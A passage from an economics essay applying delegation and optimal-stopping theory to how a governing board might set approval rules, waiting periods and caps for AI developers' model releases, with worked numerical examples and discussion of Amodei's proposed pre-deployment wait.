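*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) works out the best menu for any number of equally likely, evenly spaced states. It compares the problem to instructing a jury. Jurors unsure whether a defendant committed murder may compromise on manslaughter, even if the evidence rules manslaughter out, so courts tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. When the bias is too large for the principal to get its ideal action in every state, the best menu leaves gaps just wide enough to deter the agent from such compromises. In the lower states, the agent is exactly indifferent between the action it takes and the next one up.

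For the three kinds of model and a bias of 0.3, their formula gives tiers at about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03, with a loss of only 0.002. If nothing can be more open than full release, the board can still get a loss of about 0.003 by moving the middle tier from 0.5 to just above 0.6. The middle tier is then too open for the developer of a model that should stay closed, but open enough to satisfy the developer of a model that deserves limited release. Moving the middle tier is therefore far better for the board than removing it.

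As the bias grows, all the actions in Anesi and Seidmann's best menu first shift upwards, and then the menu loses its top action. With three kinds of model, it loses the top action at a bias of 0.5, and only one action remains above 0.75. As the number of kinds increases, the gaps between actions close and the menu approaches the familiar interval with a cap. So a board needs to know whether its models fall into a few kinds or vary by degree before it can tell whether a middle tier would tempt the expert.

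### Middle tiers and the effort to investigate

So far the developer has known the state from the start. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, showed that if an agent has to gather information, a principal may want to remove intermediate actions, even when the two would agree completely once they knew the facts. Intermediate actions suit someone who knows little, so removing them gives the agent more reason to gather information.

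Ball and Gao add bias to this problem. Their agent begins with no private information and chooses how much effort to put into an experiment, which either reveals the state exactly or reveals nothing. The principal sees neither the effort nor the result. Ball and Gao prove that the best menu always takes one of three forms:

- A hollow set has a gap around the agent's initial favourite and a cap higher than an informed agent would get. An agent who learns nothing has to settle for one end of the gap, which makes ignorance more costly, while the higher cap makes knowledge more rewarding.
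- An interval has no gap, but its cap lies below the agent's initial favourite and above the principal's.
- A high-point set adds to a low interval one isolated action that both parties think is too high in every state. The agent picks it only after learning that the state is very high, and having it available makes investigating more attractive.

When states are evenly spread, a hollow set is best for any bias up to 0.25, whatever investigation costs. It is never best for a bias above about 0.36, and between those values, whether it is best depends on the cost. Ball and Gao construct a case in which a high-point set is best, but they found no such case in a numerical search with a standard cost function.

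In their model, the principal can make the gap exactly as wide as needed. Removing a whole tier is less precise. Suppose b = 0.1, there are five evenly spaced tiers, and investigating would show the developer the true state but lower its payoff by 0.1. Without investigating, the developer would prefer 0.6. It investigates if knowing the state would raise its payoff by more than 0.1.

| Tiers allowed | Developer's gain from knowing the state | Does it investigate? | Board's loss |
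|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.088 | No | 0.083 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.093 | No | 0.146 |
| 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.169 | Yes | 0.046 |
| 0, 1 | 0.160 | Yes | 0.093 |

Removing only the tier at 0.5 increases the board's loss, because the uninformed developer moves up to 0.75. Removing 0.75 as well leaves no tier near 0.6, so the developer investigates, and the board's loss is almost half what it was with all five tiers. Allowing only go or no-go also leads the developer to investigate, but the board loses more than it did when an uninformed developer picked the middle tier. If the investigation had cost less than 0.088, the developer would have investigated even with all five tiers available, and the board would have lost only 0.015.

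A board should therefore remove middle tiers to encourage investigation only if it thinks the developer would otherwise skip it. If the board can require the tests directly and check that the developer ran them, it doesn't need to give up useful tiers. Ball and Gao also assume that an experiment either succeeds completely or fails completely. Safety testing usually produces partial answers, which they leave to future work.

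They also find that a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one. With an unbiased agent, a gap in the menu around the agent's initial favourite also removes the principal's favourite, so the principal suffers whenever the experiment fails. With a small bias, the two favourites differ, so the menu can exclude the agent's and keep the principal's. In their example with evenly spread states, the ideal bias is never more than about 0.045, so the result hardly justifies looking for a biased developer.

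For a board that doesn't know how likely different states are, the best random rule in He and colleagues' paper also has a gap, which runs from about 0.41 to 0.59 at a bias of 0.5. They compare this to how companies approve investments, where a project stays at the status quo until it passes a review and then gets a much larger budget. But at a bias of 0.1, the gap is only about 0.00001 wide, too narrow to contain a tier.

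### How good is a simple cap?

Boards will probably find it easiest to allow every tier up to some level of openness and none beyond it. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) ask how much a principal can lose by using only rules of this type. In their model, each option has a value that only the agent sees and a known bias, which is how much more the option is worth to the agent than to the principal. A threshold menu allows every option whose bias is below some limit.

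The tier example fits this structure. With squared losses, the developer's bias towards a tier with openness a is 2ba, plus a constant that doesn't affect which tier it chooses. The bias is larger for more open tiers, so a threshold menu is the same as a cap on openness.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the values of the options are independent, the best threshold menu gives the principal at least a third of what the best possible menu would. In one of their examples, it gives no more than a third. That example has three useful options and two decoys, which have very little value but are slightly more attractive to the agent than the useful options nearby. The best possible menu leaves out the decoys, but a threshold menu can't, because any limit high enough to allow more of the useful options also allows a decoy.

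The comparison is with the best menu, which may itself be poor. In another of their examples, each of n options is worth having with probability 1/n, and the agent always takes the one it is most biased towards. Every menu then gives the principal an expected value of about 1/n, while a principal who could see the values would get a substantial fixed amount regardless of n.

The guarantee also depends on what the agent can do outside the menu. It holds if the agent always has a fallback option of fixed value, but fails if that value is random. Khodabakhsh and colleagues construct a case with a random fallback in which the best menu outperforms every threshold menu by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of options. They also show that this happens only when the best menu relies on extremely large and extremely rare gains.

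A developer can nearly always decline to release. If the board values not releasing at zero for every model, that fallback has a fixed value and doesn't break the guarantee. Its value can be random if, for instance, holding back a model sometimes deprives defenders of a tool they need against attackers who already have something similar.

Two other assumptions are a bigger obstacle for release decisions. The values of different tiers are not independent, because a model that is dangerous with open weights is likely to be dangerous through an interface too. When values are related, the guarantee weakens as the rarest combination of values becomes rarer, and no constant fraction is guaranteed. With the three kinds of model above and a bias of 0.3, the best cap loses 0.167, twice the loss from allowing only no release and full release.

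The theorem also assumes that no option has a negative value, but an unsafe release does. Adding a constant to every value would remove the negative values but make the guarantee worthless. If a board gains 1 from a safe release and loses 19 from an unsafe one, adding 19 makes not releasing worth 19 and a safe release worth 20. Never releasing anything then gives the board 95% of the most it could get, far more than the one third the theorem guarantees.

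The simplicity of a threshold matters less here than in most uses of the theorem. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that finding the best menu is computationally hard when there are many options, which is a good reason to settle for a threshold. But if a board has six tiers, including no release, only 32 menus include no release. The board can compare them all if it can estimate how each type of model would do in each tier.

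An agent's power to refuse any release also limits how the board can get it to investigate. Suppose the agent is a cautious safety team that would choose no-go if it didn't investigate. Ball and Gao's principal would remove the option the agent initially favours, but the board can't remove no-go. It can only make the release tiers more attractive to the team.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies what menu to offer someone with this kind of veto. In our terms, the proposer wants full release whatever the evidence, and knows only how likely the other party is to prefer each level of release. Suppose the board is the proposer and cares about the average level of release. If it offers the safety team only full release, the team accepts when its own ideal level is above one half. If the board adds a middle tier, some teams that would have refused full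 release will accept the middle tier, but some that would have accepted full release will also choose it.

If cautious teams are more common, with the likelihood falling in a straight line as a team's preferred level goes from 0 to 1, the middle tier raises the average level from 0.25 to 0.31. If the likelihood rises in a straight line, the middle tier lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.69. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that offering every level between the status quo and the proposer's ideal is best when the likelihood falls, and that offering only the proposer's ideal is best when it rises and the proposer cares only about the average. Such a board therefore gives less choice to a team that is more likely to agree with it, whereas a board that delegates to use an expert's knowledge usually gives such a team more.

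## Setting approval rules when release can be delayed

In practice, a no-go decision often means "not yet" rather than the final refusal assumed so far, because the developer can run more tests or add safeguards and ask again later. The board is then choosing a release date from a continuous range. It can limit the developer's discretion by setting an earliest release date or a deadline, as well as by setting a floor on the cutoff or offering a choice of tiers.

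### When waiting is worth it

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and act. Suppose the board that needs 95% confidence (it gains 1 from releasing a safe model and loses 19 from releasing an unsafe one) is now 96% sure the model is safe, so releasing today is worth 0.20. The board could instead spend a month on one more test, which is right 90% of the time for safe and unsafe models alike. The delay reduces the payoff by 0.05. If the board releases only after a pass, waiting is worth 0.74, including that reduction.

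The board should therefore wait, even though the evidence already exceeds its cutoff. With this test available, it should release the model at once only if it is more than 99.1% sure, run the test if it is between 70% and 99.1% sure, and give up on the model if it is less than 70% sure.

Delay also creates a new kind of bias. A developer with the same stakes as the board, except that it loses 0.5 from a month's delay, would release without the test above 96.5% and abandon the model below 86%. An impatient developer is too quick both to release good prospects and to drop doubtful ones, and a rule that deals with one problem can make the other worse.

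### Agents who lean early and agents who lean late

*Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a principal who must choose when to act and an agent who knows more about the right moment. In one example, an oil company is deciding when to drill. Everyone sees the oil price X, but only the regional manager knows how much oil the well holds, θ. Drilling gives the company θX − I, where I is the cost. The manager gets the same amount plus b, which is positive if the manager wants to drill earlier than the company would and negative if the manager wants to drill later.

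Because the price may rise further, the company should keep waiting after the oil's value, θX, exceeds the cost, I, and drill only when θX reaches β/(β − 1) times I. Here β depends on the interest rate and on how the price moves. If the interest rate is 4% and the price has no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, β is 2, so the company should drill when the oil is worth twice the cost. A manager with a bias of a fifth of the cost would drill when it is worth 1.6 times the cost.

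If the principal can commit to a rule, the best rule is again interval delegation. An agent biased toward late release may choose any time up to a deadline, and an agent biased toward early release may choose any time from a set date onward. If the principal cannot commit, the two cases differ sharply.

In the standard example, the right release date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the coming year. Suppose a safety team knows the date but wants to release about five weeks (a tenth of a year) later. The board keeps the decision and asks the team to say when the model is ready. When the team says "now", the board can work out that the right date was five weeks ago. It can't go back, so the best it can do is release now. The team knows this, so it has no reason to distort its advice.

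If the team is still silent 0.9 of the way through the year, the board releases the model. This is the same cap as in the standard example, but here the board can enforce it without a promise.

Suppose the agent is a developer who wants to release five weeks too early. When the developer says "now", the board can still wait five weeks, so the advice is cheap talk, as in the standard example. Grenadier and colleagues prove that in this case repeated conversations do no better than a single one at the start.

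The table gives the board's average loss, in the same units as the standard example.

| Arrangement | Safety team that leans late | Developer that leans early |
|---|---|---|
| Board keeps the decision and takes advice | 0.0087 | 0.0308 |
| Agent decides freely | 0.0100 | 0.0093 |
| Agent decides within the best limits | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |

So a board with a cautious safety team should keep the decision, wait for the team to recommend release, and release by the deadline even if the team never does. A board with an eager developer does better to hand over the decision, and does best if it waits until a tenth of the year has passed and then hands it over permanently. Grenadier and colleagues show that delegation timed this way achieves everything the best commitment could.

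In the working-paper version, Grenadier and colleagues conclude that a company should never delegate plant closures, which local managers tend to put off, but may want to delegate product launches. A developer probably wants to release a model earlier, and take it down later, than a government would. A government that controls both decisions might therefore set an earliest release date, let the developer choose when to launch after that, and keep the shutdown decision for itself.

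All this assumes the agent knows the right release date from the start. A safety team usually learns it as test results come in, and someone has to decide how long to keep testing.

### A deadline that moves with results

In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) considers an agent who wants to experiment for longer than the principal does. Successes arrive at random, more often if the project is good, and both parties can see them. Only the agent knows how promising the project looked at the outset.

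Under the best rule, the principal picks a starting belief, updates it with each public result, and stops the project when the belief falls to a cutoff. An agent who began pessimistic stops before the cutoff is reached, but still experiments for longer than the principal would like. The rule stops the most optimistic agents sooner than even the principal would want, because it doesn't account for how good their projects really are.

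Guo also describes the rule as a sliding deadline, which is easier to put in a contract. Suppose a good research line produces two successes a year on average and a poor one produces one. The principal starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the line is good and will stop when the odds fall to even. Each year without a success divides the odds by about 2.7, so the first deadline is about 17 months away. Each success doubles the odds, which extends the deadline by just over eight months.

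Guo's principal will still want to enforce the deadline when it arrives. Grenadier and colleagues point out that this would not hold if the agent preferred to experiment less than the principal. This matches their own finding about the direction of the bias.

### Lowering the cutoff to keep a developer testing

When the agent pays for the tests, the more likely problem is that the agent wants to test less. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a regulator who decides on approval and a company that runs the trials, pays more for them than the regulator does, and can quit at any time. Neither side pays the other, and the main application is drug approval.

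Both start with the same belief about whether the project is good, and both see the evidence. The evidence drifts upwards if the project is good and downwards if it is bad, with random noise. Someone who controlled both the trials and the approval would fix two levels at the start, then approve if the evidence reached the upper one and give up if it reached the lower one, regardless of how it had moved in between.

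That is no longer the best rule once the company can quit. If the evidence has gone badly and the company quits, the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator instead lowers the approval cutoff a little when the company is about to quit, though not below the level at which approval is worthwhile, the trials continue and may still yield a good product.

Suppose the same board, which needs 95% confidence, loses nothing by waiting. Both sides start 90% confident that the model is safe. The developer pays for the tests and wants approval whether or not the model is safe. The tests cost just enough that a developer facing a 99% cutoff would stop testing when confidence fell to 80%. With a 97% cutoff, the same developer would keep testing until confidence fell to 62%.

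| Rule | Board's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Cutoff of 97% throughout | 0.32 |
| Cutoff of 99% throughout | 0.42 |
| Best constant cutoff, 98.6% | 0.46 |
| 99%, lowered to 97% if confidence falls to 80% | 0.52 |
| Lowered a little at every new low | 0.62 |

The last row shows McClellan's optimal rule applied to this example. The cutoff starts at 99.6%. It drops to 99.0% if confidence falls to 80%, to 98.1% at 70%, and to 96.6% at 60%. At 53%, the cutoff would have to go below 95% to keep the developer testing, so the board rejects the model. The cutoff never goes back up, even if confidence recovers.

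In McClellan's general version, the cutoff is constant at first and starts to fall only when the company would otherwise quit. In the example, the cutoff starts falling immediately because the board loses nothing from delay and so begins with the highest cutoff the developer will accept.

A rule that lowers the standard after bad results gives the developer no reason to seek them, because at each new low the developer is only just willing to continue. The lower standard does lead to more mistakes. Of the models approved at 99.6%, one in 250 is unsafe, compared with one in 20 of those approved near 95%. Approvals that follow long and troubled testing are therefore the least reliable, and a board could reasonably watch those models more closely after release.

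McClellan sees the same logic in the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of letting companies run another trial after a failed one. If the second trial has to show as much improvement as the first but starts from worse evidence, approval requires less total evidence than before. The agency also relaxed its criteria for Alzheimer's drugs after a long series of failed trials had discouraged companies from running more.

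The argument for a falling cutoff is weaker for AI models if releasing one is worth far more to the developer than the tests cost. Such a developer will hardly ever quit testing, so the board can keep a high cutoff throughout. The argument is stronger when the tests are slow enough that the developer would lose its lead, or when a small developer has to pay for an outside laboratory. It also requires results that the board can verify. McClellan suggests that the regulator could require companies to register their experiments in advance, so that they can't leave out those with bad results.

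### A fast track that can expire

The company may also have private information about its product before the trials start. McClellan supposes that this makes it either optimistic or pessimistic. The regulator would like to apply a lower approval standard to an optimistic company, but then a pessimistic one would claim to be optimistic too.

The answer may be a fast track, in which a company that reports good prospects gets a low approval cutoff and a failure level for the evidence. If the evidence falls to that level, the regulator abruptly raises the cutoff rather than rejecting the product. The cutoff then gradually falls again as the evidence reaches new lows.

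The threat of losing the fast track works because the two kinds of company expect different test results. Suppose a developer gets fast approval if the tests multiply the odds of safety by four, and loses the fast track if they divide the odds by four. A safe model fails 20% of the time and an unsafe one 80%. A developer that is 95% sure its model is safe then expects a 23% chance of losing the fast track, while one that is only 60% sure expects a 44% chance. The penalty therefore deters a developer that overstates its confidence much more than one that reports it honestly.

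Raising the cutoff also does less damage than rejection. The regulator raises it just enough that a pretender would give up, which hurts the pretender as much as rejection would. An honest developer who has been unlucky remains confident enough to continue, so the regulator could still approve a good model.

The Food and Drug Administration has had a fast-track designation since 1988 and an accelerated approval programme since 1992. Companies apply before clinical trials start and can lose their place if the results disappoint. McClellan argues that the possibility of removal makes the lower standard workable, so a fast track that nobody can lose would attract the wrong applicants.

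Private information also changes who should pay for testing. Higher testing costs for the company always hurt the regulator when both sides know the same things, because the company stops testing sooner. They can help when the company knows more, since only a company that believes in its product will pay them. A government that subsidised safety testing for every developer would lose this way of identifying those that believe in their products.

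The fast track needs more commitment than the falling cutoff does. When the company has no private information, McClellan finds an equilibrium with the same outcome even if the regulator can't make binding promises. When the company has private information, the regulator may have to promise a company that admits to poor prospects a cutoff so low that the regulator loses by approving at it. A board that expects to break such a promise should not offer the menu, because developers will not believe it.

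### When the regulator does not know what the developer will learn

McClellan's regulator sees every test result. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by contrast, the developer learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while developing it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Development is irreversible, and the developer always wants at least as much of it as the regulator would with the same information. The regulator looks for the rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all possible learning processes.

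One such rule charges the developer a fixed fee to take part, lets it develop freely up to a certain level, and forbids anything beyond that. The rules discussed so far did not involve payments, but Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the fee can also represent legal or administrative barriers.

The developer should be free to decide whether to continue below the limit, because its own information is then useful to the regulator. A developer that leans towards continuing will stop only if the news is bad enough that the regulator would have stopped too. A tax on each step of development would interfere with this decision.

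The hard limit protects against what the paper calls weak optimism. Suppose the developer will proceed to the next stage if it is at least 85% sure of safety, but the board wants 95%. Each stage brings just enough reassurance to keep the developer at 86%. By the board's standards, each stage loses 1.8 on average, so ten stages lose 18. The developer never learns anything that would make it stop, so without a hard limit the losses can grow indefinitely.

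This can easily happen with a technology whose harms are rare and severe. Every month without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, which may be enough for the developer to continue but never enough to satisfy the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that in the worst case for a rule such as a steady tax, a period with no learning at all is followed by a long absence of bad news that leaves the developer only just willing to continue.

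A permanent limit would also stop a technology that turned out to be safe. The fixed limit is optimal only while the regulator's beliefs stay the same, which the paper treats as a benchmark or a description of the short run. If the regulator is learning too, the limit should depend only on the regulator's current beliefs. A developer's assurances should not change it unless they come with evidence the regulator can assess, so a regulator without its own experts will have to keep its first limit.

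### Giving up authority to an expert who must still learn

A board might prefer to let the expert start investigating while it keeps the right to step in. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies a biased agent who starts out knowing no more than the principal, learns privately whether a project is profitable, and reports back. The principal has to balance letting the agent learn more against acting promptly on what the agent learns. An agent who wants the project to go ahead has a reason to delay reporting bad news, so a long investigation may inform the principal too late.

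The principal's right to step in can also affect what the expert investigates. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information*, compare complete delegation with a flexible arrangement that lets the principal end the learning early. An expert who fears being stopped early may choose sources of information that are even worse for the principal than those they would choose with full authority.

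Keeping the right to step in is riskiest when the principal and the expert nearly agree, because the threat of being stopped early can lead the expert to choose worse sources. The principal then has to weigh that harm against the benefit of being able to step in, and may do best to give up authority completely. If they disagree strongly, the threat doesn't change which sources the expert uses, so keeping the right to step in can only help.

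A board that largely trusts its safety team might therefore promise it a fixed testing period that the board won't cut short. Otherwise the team may run a test that quickly gives an answer in its favour instead of a slower, more informative one. The board has no such reason to make this promise to a developer it distrusts.

### Approving now and withdrawing later

Learning can also continue after release. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a product that goes through costly tests before approval and keeps producing evidence afterwards, possibly at a different speed. If enough bad news accumulates, the product comes off the market. They compare three ways of regulating it: prior authorisation, a power to withdraw, and liability for harm.

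A board that can withdraw a model after release can reasonably set a lower approval cutoff. Suppose a board that would lose 19 from an unsafe release can detect the problem and withdraw the model after it has done a quarter of that harm. The loss is then 4.75, and the cutoff falls from 95% to 83%. If detection takes until half the harm is done, the cutoff is about 90%. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw them, and the cutoff stays at 95%.

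But withdrawal also lowers the developer's cutoff, from 85% to 59% if the developer too avoids three quarters of its loss. The disagreement interval moves from 85–95% to 59–83%, which makes it more than twice as wide. The board's expected loss from the worst release in the interval falls from 2 to 1.4, but many more releases may fall within it. Being able to reverse a release is therefore not a sufficient reason to let the developer decide on it.

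Liability directly changes the developer's cutoff. To raise the cutoff from 85% to 95% without an approval rule, liability would have to make the developer's loss from an unsafe release 19 times its gain, up from 5.7 times. This may be impossible if the harm would exceed what the company could pay. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that regulation should add to existing liability, not replace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On that view, a developer that followed every rule could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care.

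### Reading a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) also proposes a delay of fixed length. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim, according to Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to let risk prevention keep up with capabilities.

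Here the government is the principal, the developer is an agent biased toward starting early, and the decision is when to start using the model for research. A minimum wait sets an earliest start date, which is the right kind of limit for such an agent. The developer can still wait longer if it has reasons to.

The best minimum wait depends on how much earlier the developer would release a model than the government wants. Suppose the right wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 days, and the developer would release 60 days before the government thinks it should. The best minimum is then 60 days, which lowers the government's average squared loss by 29% compared with no minimum. If the developer would release at least 90 days too early, the best minimum is 90 days, and the developer always releases on the first permitted day.

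Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). In the example with a bias of 60 days, a 14-day minimum lowers the loss by 10%, about a third of the reduction from the best minimum. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

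These figures assume that the company does nothing with the new model during the wait, but it can continue its research with the previous one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait after every new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is this short because the previous model is only slightly worse than the new one.

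*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the same group's modelling, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the rule covered only much stronger models, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so the agency would need to measure progress from the last model that had gone through the full wait.

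A delay is also worth little unless somebody uses it to learn about the model and is prepared to act on what they find. In the example at the start of this section, a month's wait raised the value of the decision from 0.20 to 0.74 because the board ran a test and was prepared to act on a fail. A month with no test would have lowered the value to 0.15. Anthropic's 14-day commitment covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so safety work on the new model can go ahead. But the model becomes available on the fifteenth day regardless of the results of that work.

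Another of Anthropic's steps is closer to what the theory recommends, because it makes the end of a delay depend on evidence. The company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei has said that it will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. Lifland's modelling suggests that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. A law could also make the end of the 60-day wait depend on evidence, by treating 60 days as a minimum and requiring the developer to pass specified tests before the wait ends. Someone other than the developer should judge the results, because the developer is biased towards early release.

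## Limiting and checking discretion across many decisions

A board without public evidence can give an agent only full discretion or none over a single yes/no decision, but it has more options when the same agent decides many cases. It can limit how many or which kinds of cases the agent approves, and leave the individual choices to the agent. The record of a long run of decisions may also show whether the agent's discretion has helped.

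A developer releases too few frontier models for much of this to apply. But it also makes many smaller release decisions, such as which outside researchers may use a restricted model or which minor updates to ship.

### Rationing approvals

In the earlier example, the board gains s − 0.6 on average from a release, where s is the probability that the model is safe and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the board is deciding on only one model, it should give no discretion to a developer whose cutoff is 0.1.

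Suppose that developer has five models ready at once, and the board tells it to release exactly two. The developer picks the two safest, because it agrees with the board about which models are safer and disagrees only about how safe a model must be to release. On average these two have s = 0.83 and s = 0.67, so the board gains 0.06 per model considered. With one model at a time, the board could gain that much only if the developer's cutoff were 0.4 or closer to the board's. If the developer must release 20 models out of 50, the board's gain rises to 0.078, close to the 0.08 it would get from a developer who shared its cutoff.

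Rationing releases works because the share of models that deserve release is fairly predictable in a large batch. It fails if all the models are alike, as in McGovern and colleagues' worst case. If all five models in a batch are dangerous, requiring the developer to release two of them does harm, so the board should set a maximum rather than an exact number. An eager developer will nearly always release the maximum anyway.

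### Acceptance rates that depend on the test result

A ration can't correct an agent's bias towards the wrong cases. For example, a developer may prefer a profitable model to a slightly safer one. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) studies this kind of bias in a firm whose manager chooses which applicants to hire.

In the model, each case has a quality Q, which is what the principal gains if the agent accepts the case. The agent gains Q + B, where B is a bias that varies from case to case. Both parties see a test result T, but only the agent sees B and a signal S about quality. The agent must accept a fixed share of the cases, and there are so many cases that chance averages out. The principal's rule can set the share that the agent accepts at each test result.

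Under the best rule, the marginal case, meaning the least attractive one the agent accepts, is worth the same to the principal at every test result. Suppose instead that the marginal case is worth 2 among cases scoring 80 and 5 among those scoring 60. Accepting one more case at 60 and one fewer at 80 would leave the total number accepted unchanged and gain the principal about 3. The principal can keep improving the rule with such swaps until the marginal cases are worth the same.

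The principal can't see S or B, so it has to value these cases using only the test result and how highly the agent ranks each case among others with the same result. A high ranking partly reflects quality and partly bias, so the principal discounts it. The rule still works if, among cases with the same result, those the agent ranks higher are also better for the principal on average. Where that fails, the principal may do better by making the agent treat the cases in part of its ranking as tied and choose among them by lot.

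In Frankel's numerical example, quality, the agent's bias and the measurement errors are all normally distributed. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test measures quality with an error whose standard deviation is 2, while the error in the agent's private signal has a standard deviation of 1. The bias also has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent must accept a third of the cases. The agent knows much more about quality than the test reveals, but cares as much about its own preferences as about quality.

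Let U be the agent's expected gain from a case. By Frankel's formulas, the principal's expected gain is 0.148T + 0.262U, so at a given test result T, a one-unit rise in U raises the principal's expected gain by only about a quarter of a unit. An agent left alone would apply the same cutoff for U at every test result. But of two cases with the same U, the one with the lower test result is worse for the principal, because more of the agent's enthusiasm for it is probably bias. So the principal wants the cutoff for U to fall by 0.56 for every extra point on the test.

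At each test result, U follows a bell curve whose average rises with the result. The share of cases above the falling cutoff therefore rises along an S-shaped curve, Φ(0.655T − 0.764), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares this curve with the two extremes.

| Test result, in standard deviations from the average | Accepted if the test alone decides | Accepted under the best rule | Accepted if the agent decides freely |
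|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 22% | 32% |
| 1 | 100% | 76% | 47% |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| **Average result of accepted cases** | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| **Principal's payoff per accepted case** | 0.488 | 0.591 | 0.486 |

Full discretion and no discretion are almost equally good here, but the S-shaped rule is about a fifth better than either. An unbiased agent with the same information would give the principal 0.81.

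A steeper S gives the agent less discretion. Frankel shows that the best curve is steeper when the agent is more biased and flatter when the agent is better informed, and that its steepness doesn't depend on how many cases the agent must accept. The principal can therefore adjust the agent's discretion gradually.

### A floor on the average score

Frankel shows that the principal can let the agent accept any third of the cases, provided their average test result is high enough, and get the same outcome as if it had set an acceptance rate for every test result. In the example, the average must be at least 0.90 standard deviations above the mean.

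An agent that wants to accept a low-scoring case then has to make up for it with a high-scoring one. With the floor at 0.90, the agent behaves as if each point on the test were worth an extra 0.56, which is exactly the rate at which the principal wanted the cutoff for U to fall. The floor doesn't have to be exact, because by Frankel's formulas any floor between 0.8 and 1.0 gives the principal about 90% or more of the available improvement over using the test alone.

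Frankel also simulated small batches. An average-score floor achieves 72% of the possible improvement when the agent accepts 4 of 12 cases, and 96% when the agent accepts 32 of 96. Separate quotas for different score bands achieve 59% with 12 cases and 85% with 96. With 12 cases, the best quotas allow the agent to accept none of the four lowest-scoring cases, one of the middle four and three of the top four.

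In small batches, the principal has to adjust the floor to each batch's scores. With 12 cases, a floor fixed in advance achieves only 32% of the improvement, because in about 38% of the simulated batches even the four highest scores averaged less than the floor. In those batches, the principal had to rely on the test alone.

A board could use such a floor for minor updates, but it should not rely on an average alone. In Frankel's model, payoffs add up across cases, so several good acceptances make up for a bad one. If one release could cause a disaster, high scores elsewhere do not make up for it, so the board also needs a minimum score for each case.

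### When the principal does not know the agent's type

The best floor depends on how well informed and how biased the agent is, which Frankel calls the agent's type. If the principal doesn't know the type, it might let the agent choose from several S-shaped curves. Deciding which curves to allow looks much harder than choosing a cap, but with normal distributions Frankel turns it into an ordinary delegation problem:

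1. Any set of accepted cases comes down to two averages. One is the average test result. The other, which Frankel calls ζ (zeta), is how much the agent likes the accepted cases compared with other cases that have the same test result. Both parties gain when either average rises.
2. The possible pairs of averages fill an ellipse. Choosing on the test alone gives the highest average result and a ζ of zero, and choosing only on the agent's liking gives the reverse. Both parties want a point on the outer edge between these extremes, so all that remains is to choose one number, the position along the edge.
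3. The agent gives more weight to ζ than the principal does, because some of its liking is bias. It therefore wants a higher ζ than the principal does.

This is the standard problem of an agent who is biased upwards. Under a condition on how likely the different types are, the best rule is a cap on ζ. The principal can't observe ζ, but a higher ζ on the edge always means a lower average test result, so a floor on that average has the same effect. Like the standard cap, the best floor is right on average for the agents who choose it. Agents with little information and little bias choose a higher average than the floor requires.

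The principal gains from allowing this choice only if it is unsure how much the agent knows. If it is unsure only about the agent's bias, the agents who want a lower average are the more biased ones, and the best rule sets the same average for every agent.

Commitment matters here too, because when an agent chooses an average above the floor, the principal would still prefer a higher one and will be tempted to tighten the rule. Such an agent has kept to the rule but still fails a common test for bias, which compares the quality of marginal cases across test results. A board that audits agents with this test could punish those who needed the floor least.

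### Overrides in hiring

Frankel points out that an agent's past decisions can reveal its type. If the agent once had full discretion, the average test result and average quality of the cases it accepted are enough to work out the best rule for it. But an agent that expects this will choose differently, so it may be safer to set a common rule based on the pooled records of many agents.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) uses records of this kind from 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test, which rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, since the median worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training. By comparing locations that adopted the test at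 different times, they estimated that testing raised job tenure by about 25%.

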